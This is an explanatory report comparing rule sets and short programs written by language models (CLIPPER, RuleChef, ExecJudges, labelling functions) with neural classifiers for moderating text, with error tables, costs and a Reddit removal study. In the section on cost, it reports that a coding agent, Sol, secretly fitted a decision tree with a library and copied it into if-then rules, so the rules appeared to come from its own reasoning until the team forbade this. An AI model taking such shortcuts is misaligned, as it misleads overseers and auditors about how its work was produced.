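The default also depends on the share of violations in the training data. If only 1% of the training comments had been insults, the default would have been −2.30, and a comment that matched only the clown rule would have scored −1.15 and stayed up. Leaving it up would be right, because the rule matches 40% of insults and 4% of harmless comments, so about 91% of its matches would be harmless when insults are that rare. A platform that trains on a sample with a higher share of violations than its live traffic therefore has to lower the default before using the rules on that traffic, which means changing only one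 number.

### Spam, reviews and economics abstracts

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on five main test sets. Two cover spam, in text messages and in YouTube comments. The other three contain single sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative. None of the text tasks in the study involves detecting toxicity or enforcing a written policy, though the spam tasks come closest because most platforms forbid spam. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, wrote all the rules.

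In the fairest comparison, CLIPPER and SLIPPER both see only which words each text contains. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. With 50 examples, the errors were 29.3% and 34.2%. When the language model could also read the raw text and write regular expressions, CLIPPER's average error with 750 examples fell to 14.8%. The table shows this version's error on each test set alongside that of HS-Tree, a decision-tree learner that did best among the other classical programs with 750 examples.

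| Error in %, 750 examples | CLIPPER, raw text | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| YouTube spam | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Average | 14.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

The YouTube row exaggerates the difference. SLIPPER's error there rose from 22.5% at 200 examples to 34.0% at 750, although more examples should not increase error, and HS-Tree beat CLIPPER. Without that row, CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER shrinks from 11 points to less than 8. Classical methods can also do better than SLIPPER, which builds each rule greedily by taking whichever condition looks best at the moment. In *Better Short than Greedy*, Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021) found that boosting works consistently better when an exact search finds the best rule in each round.

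On the reviews, though, a language model has an advantage over any search of this kind, which can use only words that occur in the training texts. If "dreadful" never appears in 750 sentences, SLIPPER cannot learn that it is negative, whereas a language model that has seen "awful" and "terrible" can add "dreadful" from its background knowledge of English. Kumar and colleagues also credit this knowledge for CLIPPER's results on text. Lists of insults would presumably benefit in the same way, because there are many insults and each is rare.

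The five test sets have been public for years, so Gemini may have seen them in training. To check, the team added a task in which the classifier reads economics abstracts about inflation, 1,138 in all, and picks out the studies that rely on machine learning. The correct answers for this task came out after Gemini's training ended. With 750 examples and the raw text, CLIPPER's error was 6.9%, against 8.4% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER had only the words, its error was 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's, although it did better than SLIPPER with few examples. CLIPPER's large advantage on the older sets, where both programs also had only the words, did not reappear.

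Memorised test data could explain that. The task itself could too, because a few obvious terms such as "neural network" probably identify most machine-learning papers, and a search will find those terms once it has enough examples. Classical search also caught up on a harder task. The classifier had to read a patient's notes and choose which of 55 medical calculators a doctor needed. CLIPPER was more accurate after training on 220 notes (23.9% against 18.6%), but SLIPPER was ahead at about 3,300 (30.9% against 28.5%).

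Kumar and colleagues report only error rates for these tasks, not the precision and recall that matter for moderation. On SMS spam, where 13.4% of messages are spam, an error of 2.0% means that recall is at least about 85% and precision at least 87%. The review sets are half positive and half negative, so an error of around 20% could mean 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. At those rates, precision would be 4% if 1% of texts were violations. Raising the threshold above zero would improve precision and reduce recall, but the published figures don't show by how much. The test texts also came from the same collections as the training texts, so the results don't show how well the rules work when people change their wording to evade them.

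### RuleChef

Other systems use language models differently to build rules. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), a model reads labelled sentences and writes functions with at most ten keywords or regular expressions each. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024), the model supplies features of a text and a conventional learner produces the rules. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes the system most like CLIPPER. Both systems produce a rule set that runs without a language model, but in RuleChef the model first drafts the whole set and then repairs it.

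RuleChef sets some of the labelled texts aside and uses the rest to prompt the model one label at a time, with examples of that label and counter-examples from the others. The model writes a batch of regular expressions, and RuleChef discards any that do not run or that match arbitrary text. It collects the rule set's mistakes, groups them by type, and shows the model a few from each group along with the current rules. The model may change rules, add new ones or delete those that are too broad. RuleChef keeps a repair only if either F1 on the set-aside texts does not fall or precision rises.

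When two rules disagree, RuleChef follows the one with the higher priority instead of adding the rules together. If their priorities are equal, it follows the one with the better precision on the set-aside texts. A rule with only a few matches can have high precision by luck, so RuleChef uses the lower end of a confidence interval for precision. With a 95% interval, a rule that was right two times out of two gets 0.34, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 gets 0.89. At the end, RuleChef removes every rule whose removal doesn't make the results worse.

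Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with RuleChef on BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions. They used the five types of question that RuleChef's developers chose, including exchange rates and the arrival of a new card, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write the rules for both systems. CLIPPER builds one rule set for each type and picks the type with the highest score. In one version, the model could test up to six conditions on the full training set before settling on a rule.

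| Error in % | 50 examples | 200 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, with trial conditions | 14.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| CLIPPER, without | 16.8 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| RuleChef | 53.7 | 39.7 | 34.9 |

With 100 or more examples, RuleChef's error stayed between 34.9% and 39.7%, mainly because its rules matched only about half of the questions. After the first repairs, the model had usually replaced its original rules with one broad regular expression per type, and the procedure did not force it to return to the questions that this expression missed. Boosting does, because it gives missed questions more weight each round. When no rule matched, Kumar and colleagues assigned the most common type in the training data, which is right about one time in five. A classifier that labelled half of the questions perfectly and guessed the others in this way would have an error of 40%, so RuleChef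 may have been right nearly every time one of its rules matched.

Kovács and colleagues found something similar in their own test, where Kimi K2, a much larger model, wrote 126 rules. The rules had 97.6% precision and 61.0% recall. When Kimi K2 sorted the questions directly, it scored 98.0% on both.

RuleChef is clearly the worse system for a bank that must route every question. But most texts a moderator sees break no rule, and a text that matches nothing can stay up. A rule set that flags few texts and is nearly always right would therefore be useful for moderation, much like Bluesky's current system. However, the precision of 97.6% would probably be lower on a forum. Every question in the bank test belonged to one of the five types, so a pattern for exchange rates was never tested on texts about unrelated subjects, which make up the great majority on a forum.

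RuleChef can also learn from another model's outputs instead of labels. Kovács and colleagues gave it only the questions that a language model had received and the model's answers. After 50 of these pairs, RuleChef had 40 rules, which covered half of the test questions with a precision of 96%. A platform could do the same with Llama Guard's classifications, use the rules for the texts they match, and send the rest to Llama Guard. The rules would reproduce Llama Guard's mistakes, but people could read the rules and correct them.

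People can correct RuleChef's rules in plain English. In a separate task, finding personal information in court decisions, one rule mistook case numbers such as "1432/03" for quantities. The team added a one-sentence instruction never to match such patterns, and similar instructions for two other rules. The update took a minute and a half and two calls to the language model. It raised F1 on quantities from 5.7 to 35.6, but F1 on demographic details, which the corrections did not target, fell by 2.7 points.

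### Writing all at once or one at a time

The results on court decisions also show how much the repairs contribute. Kovács and colleagues divided the personal information into details with a recognisable format, such as dates and case numbers, and details that depend on meaning, such as names of people and organisations. They then switched on RuleChef's components one after another. In the last two rows, the language model also acts as a coordinator that reviews the rules, merges duplicates and guides the next repair.

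| Version of RuleChef | F1, format | F1, meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no repairs | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Repairs, all accepted | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Repairs, with the check on set-aside texts | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Coordinator, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| Coordinator, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

These are single runs, and repeated runs differed by about three points, so the small gaps mean little, but the large ones are informative. A language model that has seen only the task description and some examples can write a good pattern for dates at the first attempt, but its first rules for names are almost useless. Repairs greatly improve the rules for names, but they damage patterns that already worked unless they are checked on fresh texts. In moderation, phone numbers, links and known scam phrases are like dates in that a model can easily write patterns for them.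 Harassment is even harder to capture than names, because it lacks a cue like the capital letter that names tend to begin with.

Kumar and colleagues studied the same question on tables of data instead of text. Their seven tables contain facts about people, customers or water samples, and the classifier predicts, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the one-shot version, the model wrote the complete classifier as a single function. In the set-covering version, it wrote one rule at a time, and the program deleted the examples that each rule covered.

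| Error in % | 250 rows | 1,200 rows | 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one-shot | 23.9 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| Language model, boosting | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Language model, set covering | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Classical search, boosting (SLIPPER) | 23.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

Extra data helped the model only when it wrote rules one at a time. Deleting covered examples, a simpler method than boosting, worked equally well. The one-shot version was at a disadvantage because the program tested its function as a whole, and if the function failed, the classifier had no rules. With 2,000 rows, SLIPPER beat every version in the table. A language model that sees 100 rows cannot estimate the best cut-off for age or income as well as a program that counts all the rows, and its general knowledge helps less with numbers than with words. That knowledge still helps somewhat, since CLIPPER's average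 error at 250 rows rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when the team replaced all names in the tables with meaningless codes.

### The choice of model, the cost and the number of rules

On the same tables, the choice of language model had little effect on error. Six models had error rates between 23.3% and 24.8% at 250 rows. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was best, but Flash-Lite was only 0.1 points behind and cost far less. A newer and larger Gemini model was among the worst. Some powerful models were unusable because their reasoning on a single rule took many minutes.

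This probably does not carry over to text. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. Programs written by an open-weight model gave grades that were too low, and the paper concluded that such rules currently need a capable model to write them. RuleChef's results also suggest this. If unmatched questions count as errors, its error rate on BANKING77 was 39% with Kimi K2 and between 47% and 66% with Flash-Lite. A wide vocabulary and a sense of how people phrase things should matter more for rules about words than for rules about income.

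A CLIPPER run on a table of 250 rows cost about $0.04. The team also gave the whole job to general-purpose coding agents, which could look at all the data and write and run their own programs. The best of them, OpenAI's Codex with the model Sol, had an error of 22.9%, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER on the same runs. The team lists costs for some of the agents, and these ranged from $0.39 to $1.02 per run. Even if long posts made CLIPPER ten times as expensive, a platform with fourteen categories could rebuild all its rules for about $6, and the labelled examples would cost more than that.

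Sol's original error had been lower, at 20.7%. In 10 of its 24 runs, it had installed a standard machine-learning package, sometimes fitted a decision tree with it, and copied the tree into the if-then form that the instructions required. When the team forbade this, the error rose to 22.9%. A platform might not mind the copying, since the copied rules were just as readable and more accurate. But an auditor who could read those rules and predict every verdict still couldn't tell from them that the conditions came from an algorithm rather than the agent's own reasoning.

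CLIPPER's rule sets for tables are usually short. The median was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, although one set had 74. A set with few rules can still be hard to read, because one regular expression can contain dozens of alternatives. In another test, CLIPPER wrote functions that extract values such as a patient's age or sodium level from medical notes. A typical set had six rules of about a dozen lines each, or about 80 lines per value. Checking that would take perhaps a quarter of an hour and require a moderator who can read code.

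### Harmful content

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model writes a complete rule set and only those rules are used to classify harmful content. Such tests seem to be missing for Jigsaw's collections of toxic comments, ToxicChat (real prompts to a chatbot), HateXplain and the benchmarks of unsafe prompts, so the available evidence is indirect.

The closest result comes from *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used word rules as a baseline for another method. For each of several tasks, the researchers trained a small language model as a classifier, then tried to reproduce its outputs with a linear model based only on whether each of 16 words was present. They chose the words statistically, not with a language model. The table shows how often the word rules agreed with the classifier, how often a constant answer would have agreed with it, and how often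 the classifier matched the human labels.

| Task | 16 words | Constant answer | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 92.3% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 56.2% | 90.5% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 57.2% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain (three classes) | 65.3% | 47.7% | 62.2% |

Sixteen words are nearly enough to detect spam but nearly useless for detecting toxicity, because spammers repeat the same few offers while people can be toxic in any vocabulary. CLIPPER's 2.0% error on SMS spam is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on abusive comments. Its results on reviews are probably a better guide, since the 16 words did almost as badly on sentiment as on toxicity. Judging by those results, CLIPPER might classify 75% to 80% of comments correctly on a balanced set of toxic and harmless ones. This is a guess, because the datasets differ and abusive users, unlike reviewers, have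 a reason to hide what they mean from a filter.

The limit of 16 words is severe, and a single CLIPPER rule can list more than that. Adding words raises agreement slowly, from 61.4% with one word to 74.6% with 32, averaged over five of the tasks. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 16 words with 16 signals from inside the trained classifier, an equally simple sum reproduced 90.5% of its verdicts on toxicity, so the simple form of the rules does not seem to be what limits agreement. In one comment, the signal named "hate" responded to "dark" and "shameless", although the word "hate" did not occur.

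The results on HateXplain are more encouraging for the word rules, which agreed with the classifier almost as often as the internal signals did (65.3% against 66.0%). A linear model based on word frequencies had already slightly outperformed GPT-6 Sol on the same three-way task. Openly hateful posts often contain slurs, which a word list can catch. But agreeing with the classifier is a modest achievement on this dataset, because the classifier itself matched the annotators on only 62.2% of posts.

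*Rule By Example* (2023) describes how broad keyword rules for hate speech flag a lot of harmless text, while strict ones miss hateful posts that express the same idea in different words. To address this, the paper trains two neural networks, one to encode the rules and one to encode the posts, and matches posts to rules by similarity of meaning. This loses the transparency of a rule set, because nobody can compute the similarity by hand.

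The missing experiment would be easy to do because CLIPPER's code is public and a run costs cents. Researchers could train the rules on one collection of toxic comments, test them on another where violations are as rare as on a real platform, and compare their recall with Llama Guard's at a fixed false-positive rate.

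## Short programs that stand in for a language-model judge

CLIPPER and RuleChef learn their rules mainly from labelled texts. A platform with a new policy may have no labelled posts, so it would help if a language model could turn the policy itself into a program. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Emory, Stanford and Waterloo, tests this idea on search engines.

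To compare search engines, assessors grade how relevant each document is to a search topic. Many researchers now give this job to a language model, which has to process every document. In a method called ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes programs once for each topic, and those programs then grade any number of documents without a language model. Content moderation also requires applying a written standard to a great many texts, although harm is quite different from relevance.

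### From guidelines to code

For each topic, Opus receives the query, the official definitions of the grades, the usual share of each grade, some graded passages from other topics and five ungraded passages from this topic. On most of the test collections, the program it writes answers four yes-or-no questions about a passage: whether it is about the subject, whether it contains at least part of an answer, whether it states the exact answer, and whether it is mainly about the query.

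A fixed formula outside the program turns the answers into a grade. An off-topic passage gets 0, and an on-topic passage without an answer gets 1. A passage with some answer gets 2, or 3 if it states the exact answer and is mainly about the query. Opus writes three programs independently. ExecJudges averages their grades and rounds down because single programs tended to grade too high during development.

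One query is about when the Salvation Army was founded. The first program checks that the passage mentions the Salvation Army, then looks for a sentence that contains wording about a founding and either 1865 or 1878. All three programs give a 3 to a passage that describes the founding in London's East End in 1865. A passage that says only that the name came into use in 1878 gets 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, which is rounded down to 0. The human assessors also gave the first passage a 3 and the second a 0.

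Opus wrote the two years into the code, taking them either from its own knowledge or from the sample passages. The program can therefore detect an answer but not work one out.

The median program has about 70 lines, with six to eight regular expressions and often a list of a dozen or more terms. The program for the topic of whale watching in California lists about 60 Californian places. It accepts an article only if the article mentions these places at least half as often as places elsewhere, such as Hawaii and Alaska. The team did not measure how well people can read and check rules like this, though they look easy to follow.

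### Agreement with human assessors

The table shows how well the programs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with trained assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, as measured by Krippendorff's α. An α of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and large differences in grade lower it more than small ones. The DL collections contain short queries and passages. Robust04 and TREC-COVID have longer documents, and their topics include a description of what counts as relevant. In the last two columns, Opus and Sonnet also saw 16 graded passages from the topic itself.

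| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| DL 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DL 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DL 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| DL 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The team designed the method on the first two collections and adjusted it after a pilot on the third, so the last four are the fairer test. Without labels, the programs match Sonnet on only one of these four, DL 2022, and Sonnet beats them there when it grades one passage at a time. With 16 labels, they clearly beat Sonnet on DL 2022, roughly tie on DL 2023 and stay about 0.05 behind on the longer documents.

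The team picked these 16 passages to cover every grade, which requires documents that somebody has already graded. Three passages chosen for their overlap with the query's words barely helped. An established platform can get graded examples more easily than a search evaluator can, because it can draw on its past decisions to remove posts or leave them up.

Robust04 comes closest to moderation in one respect: relevant documents are rare, as violations are, making up only 3.5% of the collection. But on average, nine of the 16 labelled documents per topic were relevant. A neural classifier trained on these labels marked far too many documents as relevant, and its α was 0.13, compared with 0.42 for the programs. Opus probably avoided this mistake because its prompt gave the true share of each grade. A platform could also state in its prompt how rare violations are.

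Neural classifiers trained on more labels score higher than the programs. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes a separate classifier for each topic. With 64 to 256 labels per topic, these classifiers reached an α of 0.81 to 0.88 on DL 2020 when judging only whether a passage was relevant at all. The programs reached 0.67 with 16 labels. Part of the difference comes from topics where nearly all or nearly none of the passages are relevant. On topics with more than 50 relevant passages, the 64-label classifier scored only 0.68.

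### Topics that defeat the programs

Without labels, the programs' worst error was to give a 0 to passages that deserved a 3. They did this with more than a quarter of the top-grade passages in DL 2019 and DL 2020, although Sonnet also did it with 24% and 17%, respectively. Four topics in each year accounted for at least 90% of the programs' errors of this kind.

One query from DL 2022 asks what cold bridging is. A relevant passage explains that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. Every program searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", and the passage contains none of these, so they all scored it 0. On another topic, the programs searched for "family advocate" or "parent advocate" and missed a passage about the duties of a child advocate. After Opus received labelled passages about other kinds of advocate, its new programs accepted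 the child advocate passage.

With labels, the programs did best on topics about a named person or thing, such as the fruit mamey, because a relevant passage has to name it. They did worse than the neural classifier on topics that ask for a number or a comparison, such as a singer's net worth or the difference between a hotel and a motel.

Using three programs gives little protection against errors like the one on cold bridging, because all three looked for the same phrases. They disagreed no more often on topics where they did badly than on topics where they did well, so a platform could not rely on disagreement to show which policy categories the programs handle badly.

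Repairing the programs also barely helped on passages that weren't used for the repairs. When Opus revised each program after seeing its errors on the 16 labelled passages, errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but α on all other passages changed by at most 0.006.

The team also tried a single program for all topics, which could use general signs of relevance but no topic-specific vocabulary. Its α on the first three collections was 0.12, 0.08 and −0.09. Nearly all the success of ExecJudges therefore depends on that vocabulary.

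### Rankings and the break-even point

Evaluators want relevance grades mainly to rank search systems. The team compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Rankings based on the programs' grades had a τ of 0.87 to 0.91 with the official rankings, and 0.93 to 0.94 with 16 labels. A τ of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The best systems are harder to separate, and among the top ten in DL 2022, τ was only 0.24 without labels and 0.69 with them.

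Rankings can be accurate even when many grades are wrong, because errors on single passages partly cancel out over dozens of topics. A crude text-similarity method had an α of just 0.25 on DL 2020 but a τ of 0.86. This averaging doesn't help someone whose post a platform wrongly removes, so agreement (α) is the better guide for moderation.

Writing the programs for a topic costs $0.17 to $0.24 without labels and $0.20 to $0.49 with 16. Sonnet, grading up to 100 passages per call, costs about $0.60 per thousand short passages and $2.00 per thousand long documents. The break-even point is the cost of writing divided by the cost of one judgment:

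$$\frac{\$0.21}{\$0.0006} = 350 \text{ short passages}, \qquad \frac{\$0.40}{\$0.002} = 200 \text{ long documents}$$

Sonnet is cheaper when there are fewer documents to grade. It graded the test passages of the five DL collections for $0.05 to $0.09 per topic, at most about half the cost of writing the programs. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels.

A platform can reuse a program because it applies the same policy to every post, whereas a search evaluator needs new programs for every topic. Even compared with Jev, which costs $33 per million texts, a program that cost $0.49 would pay for itself after about 15,000 posts, a number a large platform would reach within seconds.

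### Labelling functions and the vote

Language models began writing classification programs as a way to label training data. A labelling function is a short program that votes for a label or abstains, and its coverage is the share of texts on which it votes. People used to write these functions by hand. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, first presented in 2023, in which OpenAI's Codex wrote them instead. One of its functions labelled a YouTube comment as spam if it contained "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and as harmless otherwise, so it would label "I like this song" as spam.

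In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023) had GPT-3.5 propose much narrower rules. Their system, DataSculpt, showed the model 50 texts one at a time and asked it for keywords or short phrases that indicate the label. DataSculpt then discarded any keyword that was right less than 60% of the time on a labelled set. The table gives averages for single functions.

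| | Functions | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam, by hand | 73 | 0.7% | 97.3% |
| SMS spam, ScriptoriumWS | 8 | 81.5% | 89.7% |
| SMS spam, DataSculpt | 164 | 0.7% | 91.3% |
| YouTube spam, by hand | 10 | 17.0% | 82.6% |
| YouTube spam, ScriptoriumWS | 9 | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| YouTube spam, DataSculpt | 76 | 2.5% | 73.9% |

Broad functions cover more texts and make more mistakes. ScriptoriumWS's figures for SMS seem to balance the two well, partly because about 87% of the messages are harmless. A function that called every message harmless would have 100% coverage and 87% accuracy, which is almost as accurate as these functions. For moderation, coverage is useful only if votes for "violation" are counted separately.

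Each keyword function is narrow, but DataSculpt's 76 YouTube keywords together covered 81% of the comments. When Guan and colleagues removed the 60% requirement for keywords from a larger version of DataSculpt, coverage on YouTube rose from 82% to 86%, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on the resulting labels fell from 88% to 80%.

Combining functions by vote can correct some of their errors. If three programs are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. When accuracies differ, the best weight for a program with accuracy a, again assuming independent errors and equally common labels, is

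$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A program that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five programs like the second. Software such as Snorkel estimates the accuracies without labelled texts, from how often the programs agree. The gain from weighting is uncertain because programs that search for similar words make the same mistakes. With ScriptoriumWS's functions, Snorkel did better than a simple majority vote on YouTube spam (76% accuracy against 72%) but worse on SMS spam (an F1 of 0.63 against 0.67).

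*The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used ten programs per task. On the spam and review tasks, together they covered between 78% and 100% of the texts. The paper used Snorkel to combine the programs' votes into labels, then trained a small neural network on those labels. On YouTube spam, this network was 89.1% accurate, compared with 87.1% for one trained on labels that GPT-3.5 had assigned directly. On SMS spam, the two had nearly the same F1, 0.900 and 0.907. On Yelp reviews, the programs did much worse, with 57.5% accuracy against 84.5%. Using programs cut the cost of labelling 7,569 medical documents with GPT-4 from $1,200 to $0.70.

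But these scores come from the neural network, which nobody can read. A platform that wants a transparent classifier has to use the votes of the ten programs alone, which scored 0.92 on YouTube spam but only 0.64 on SMS spam. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported an F1 of 0.85 for its labels on YouTube, against 0.72 for ALCHEmist's, in its own comparison. Its system is harder to inspect because it adds word-frequency classifiers and functions based on BERT, a neural network.

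### Programs that judge answers

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) moved from labelling to judging in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses programs to choose the better of two answers from an AI assistant. *ExecRubrics* (2026), by three of the researchers who later built ExecJudges, turns written scoring criteria for long answers into code.

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) presents the latest version of the 2025 system. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs, and the best of them, fewer than twenty, voted. They agreed with the reference preferences 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. They were about as accurate as a language model with 13 billion weights and 47 times as fast. Sending the pairs on which the programs were unsure to a small language model worked better than using either alone, usually when the model received 32% to 42% of the pairs.

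The team also had a coding agent edit the programs so that they no longer rewarded bullet points and similar formatting, with mixed results. After the edit, adding such formatting to an answer changed 14% of verdicts, down from 23%. However, the formatted answer won 53% of the time, up from 49%, even though the two answers were equally good.

### From relevance to policy

The design of ExecJudges would suit a written policy. For the cooking forum, one function could check whether a comment addresses another member, a second whether it contains an insult, and a third whether it quotes someone. A fixed formula would combine their answers, as in von Cossel's question tree, but no language model would be needed at run time. Moderators could improve the test for insults without changing the policy's logic.

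The vocabulary is harder to carry over. A ban on advertising a particular drug resembles the topic about mamey, because most adverts have to name the drug. Harassment need not contain any particular word, and a ban on it covers far more situations than a search topic does. Paraphrases like the one about cold bridging are also common in harassment, whereas they are only an occasional problem in search.

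ExecJudges did not test what happens when someone stuffs a page with keywords or tunes a search system to a published program. Evading a moderation program is probably easier than either, because abusive users only need to leave words out. The cold-bridging passage got past every program even though its writer wasn't trying to evade them.

Passing doubtful cases to a language model helps less in moderation than it did with pairs of answers, where most of the programs voted on over 95% of the pairs. Most forum posts break no rule and would match no pattern, but a well-disguised insult wouldn't match one either. Sending every unmatched post to a language model would save almost nothing, and leaving them all up would mean leaving up the disguised insults too.

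## Word scores compared with Llama Guard 2 on Reddit removals

A program that searches for fixed phrases can't assess a comment that contains none of them. A table that scores ordinary words and phrases works on almost any comment, because most of the words people use have scores and weak signs can add up. Kim and colleagues built such tables for Reddit communities by learning from moderators' past removals. They compared the tables with ChatGPT, Llama Guard 2 and BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Scores for three-word phrases did about as well as ChatGPT and far better than Llama Guard 2.

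The test used real decisions by forum moderators, so it is closer to everyday moderation than most of the evidence on transparent classifiers. But the scores in the comparison came from a neural network, not the printed table, and the data have several flaws.

### How the network scores a phrase

The removed comments come from *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018). Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues logged Reddit comments as users posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities. Kim and colleagues left out three communities that no longer exist and added as many kept comments as removed ones, using kept comments from October and November 2016. The median community had about 18,000 comments for training.

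Moderators remove whole comments, so the data contain no labels for single words. To get around this, the team trained BERT on comments cut in two. One part is a random stretch of the comment, and the other is everything else, with a blank where the stretch was. The network scores each part separately, and training adjusts it until the sum of the two scores predicts what the moderators did:

$$P(\text{removed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1+s_2)}}$$

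Suppose the random stretch in "You clown, this recipe needs salt" is the word "clown". If "clown" scores +2.2 and the rest of the comment scores −1.1, the sum is 1.1 and the probability of removal is 75%. Because the stretches vary in length, the network also learns to score short ones. After training, the team could enter "clown" alone and get its probability of removal, which would be 90% in this example.

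Each community has its own network. To make the printed table, the team collected phrases of one to nine words from high-scoring passages. They used the language model Llama 3 to pick the 10,000 most natural phrases of each length, then scored those phrases for every community.

To test how well short phrases predict removals, the team scored every run of three consecutive words in a comment and averaged the scores. "You clown, this recipe needs salt" has four such runs. If they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5, and the forum removes the comment. If the commenter adds "and a hotter oven", four more runs at 0.3 each lower the average to 0.43, so the comment stays up even though it contains the same insult.

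### The comparison

Kim and colleagues tested each classifier on 100 comments per community and averaged the results over the 97 communities.

| Classifier | Trained on the community's removals | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole comment | yes | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase-scoring network, comment in two parts | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase-scoring network, three-word windows | yes | 0.69 | 0.83 |
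| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), with the community's name | no | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, with the community's rules | no | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 2, with the community's name | no | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 2, with the name and definitions of toxicity | no | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The three-word windows and ChatGPT have nearly equal F1 scores, but the windows lead by 11 points in AUC. Neither F1 score is impressive, since flagging every comment in a balanced test gives 0.67. The windows' F1 is probably low because averaging pulls all scores towards the middle, so the usual threshold of 0.5 may be a poor choice. If the scores of removed and kept comments follow two equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.75 with a threshold halfway between the curves' centres. The same calculation gives 0.82 for BERT, close to the measured 0.81.

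None of these classifiers could safely remove comments without a human check. Moderators remove only about 5% of Reddit comments. At that removal rate, only 14% of the windows' flags would be correct, given their estimated recall of 75% and false-positive rate of 25%. About 19% of BERT's flags would be correct.

Llama Guard 2's F1 of 0.18 means it caught only about a tenth of the removed comments, assuming at least half of its flags were right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between Reddit and the AI conversations Meta built it for. The mismatch is a good explanation for low recall, but not for an AUC below 0.5, which means kept comments tended to get higher scores than removed ones. A model that is merely unsuited to the task should have an AUC close to 0.5.

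The team may have read the scores in the wrong direction, for example by using the probability of "safe" as the score for removal. That would also explain why definitions of toxicity raised F1 but lowered AUC. With the scores reversed, Llama Guard 2's AUC would be between 0.58 and 0.65, still well below the windows' 0.83.

As in the hate-speech test on HateXplain, the trained classifiers also had the advantage of learning from the people whose decisions they had to predict. ChatGPT and Llama Guard 2 lacked this advantage, and both date from 2024. In the test on Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 was far better than Llama Guard 4, so a rerun with current models would probably improve ChatGPT's results more than Llama Guard's.

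### Could a printed table do the same?

Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and the printed table contains 10,000 at most. Most windows in a new comment are therefore missing from it, and only the network can score them. A moderator can see which windows raised a comment's average but cannot work out why the network gave them those scores. Kim and colleagues did not test the table alone, so their result is not evidence for a transparent classifier in the strict sense.

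An older result is better evidence. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a simpler program, fastText, on the same communities' removals and reached an average F1 of 0.71. FastText represents each word and phrase of up to three words as a list of numbers, averages the lists and applies a set of weights to the average. Applying the weights to each list before averaging gives the same answer, so the classifier could be printed as a table with one fixed score per word or phrase, and a person could calculate every verdict by hand. Its F1 is not directly comparable with the windows' 0.69 because the kept comments were different, but it suggests a real table need not do much worse.

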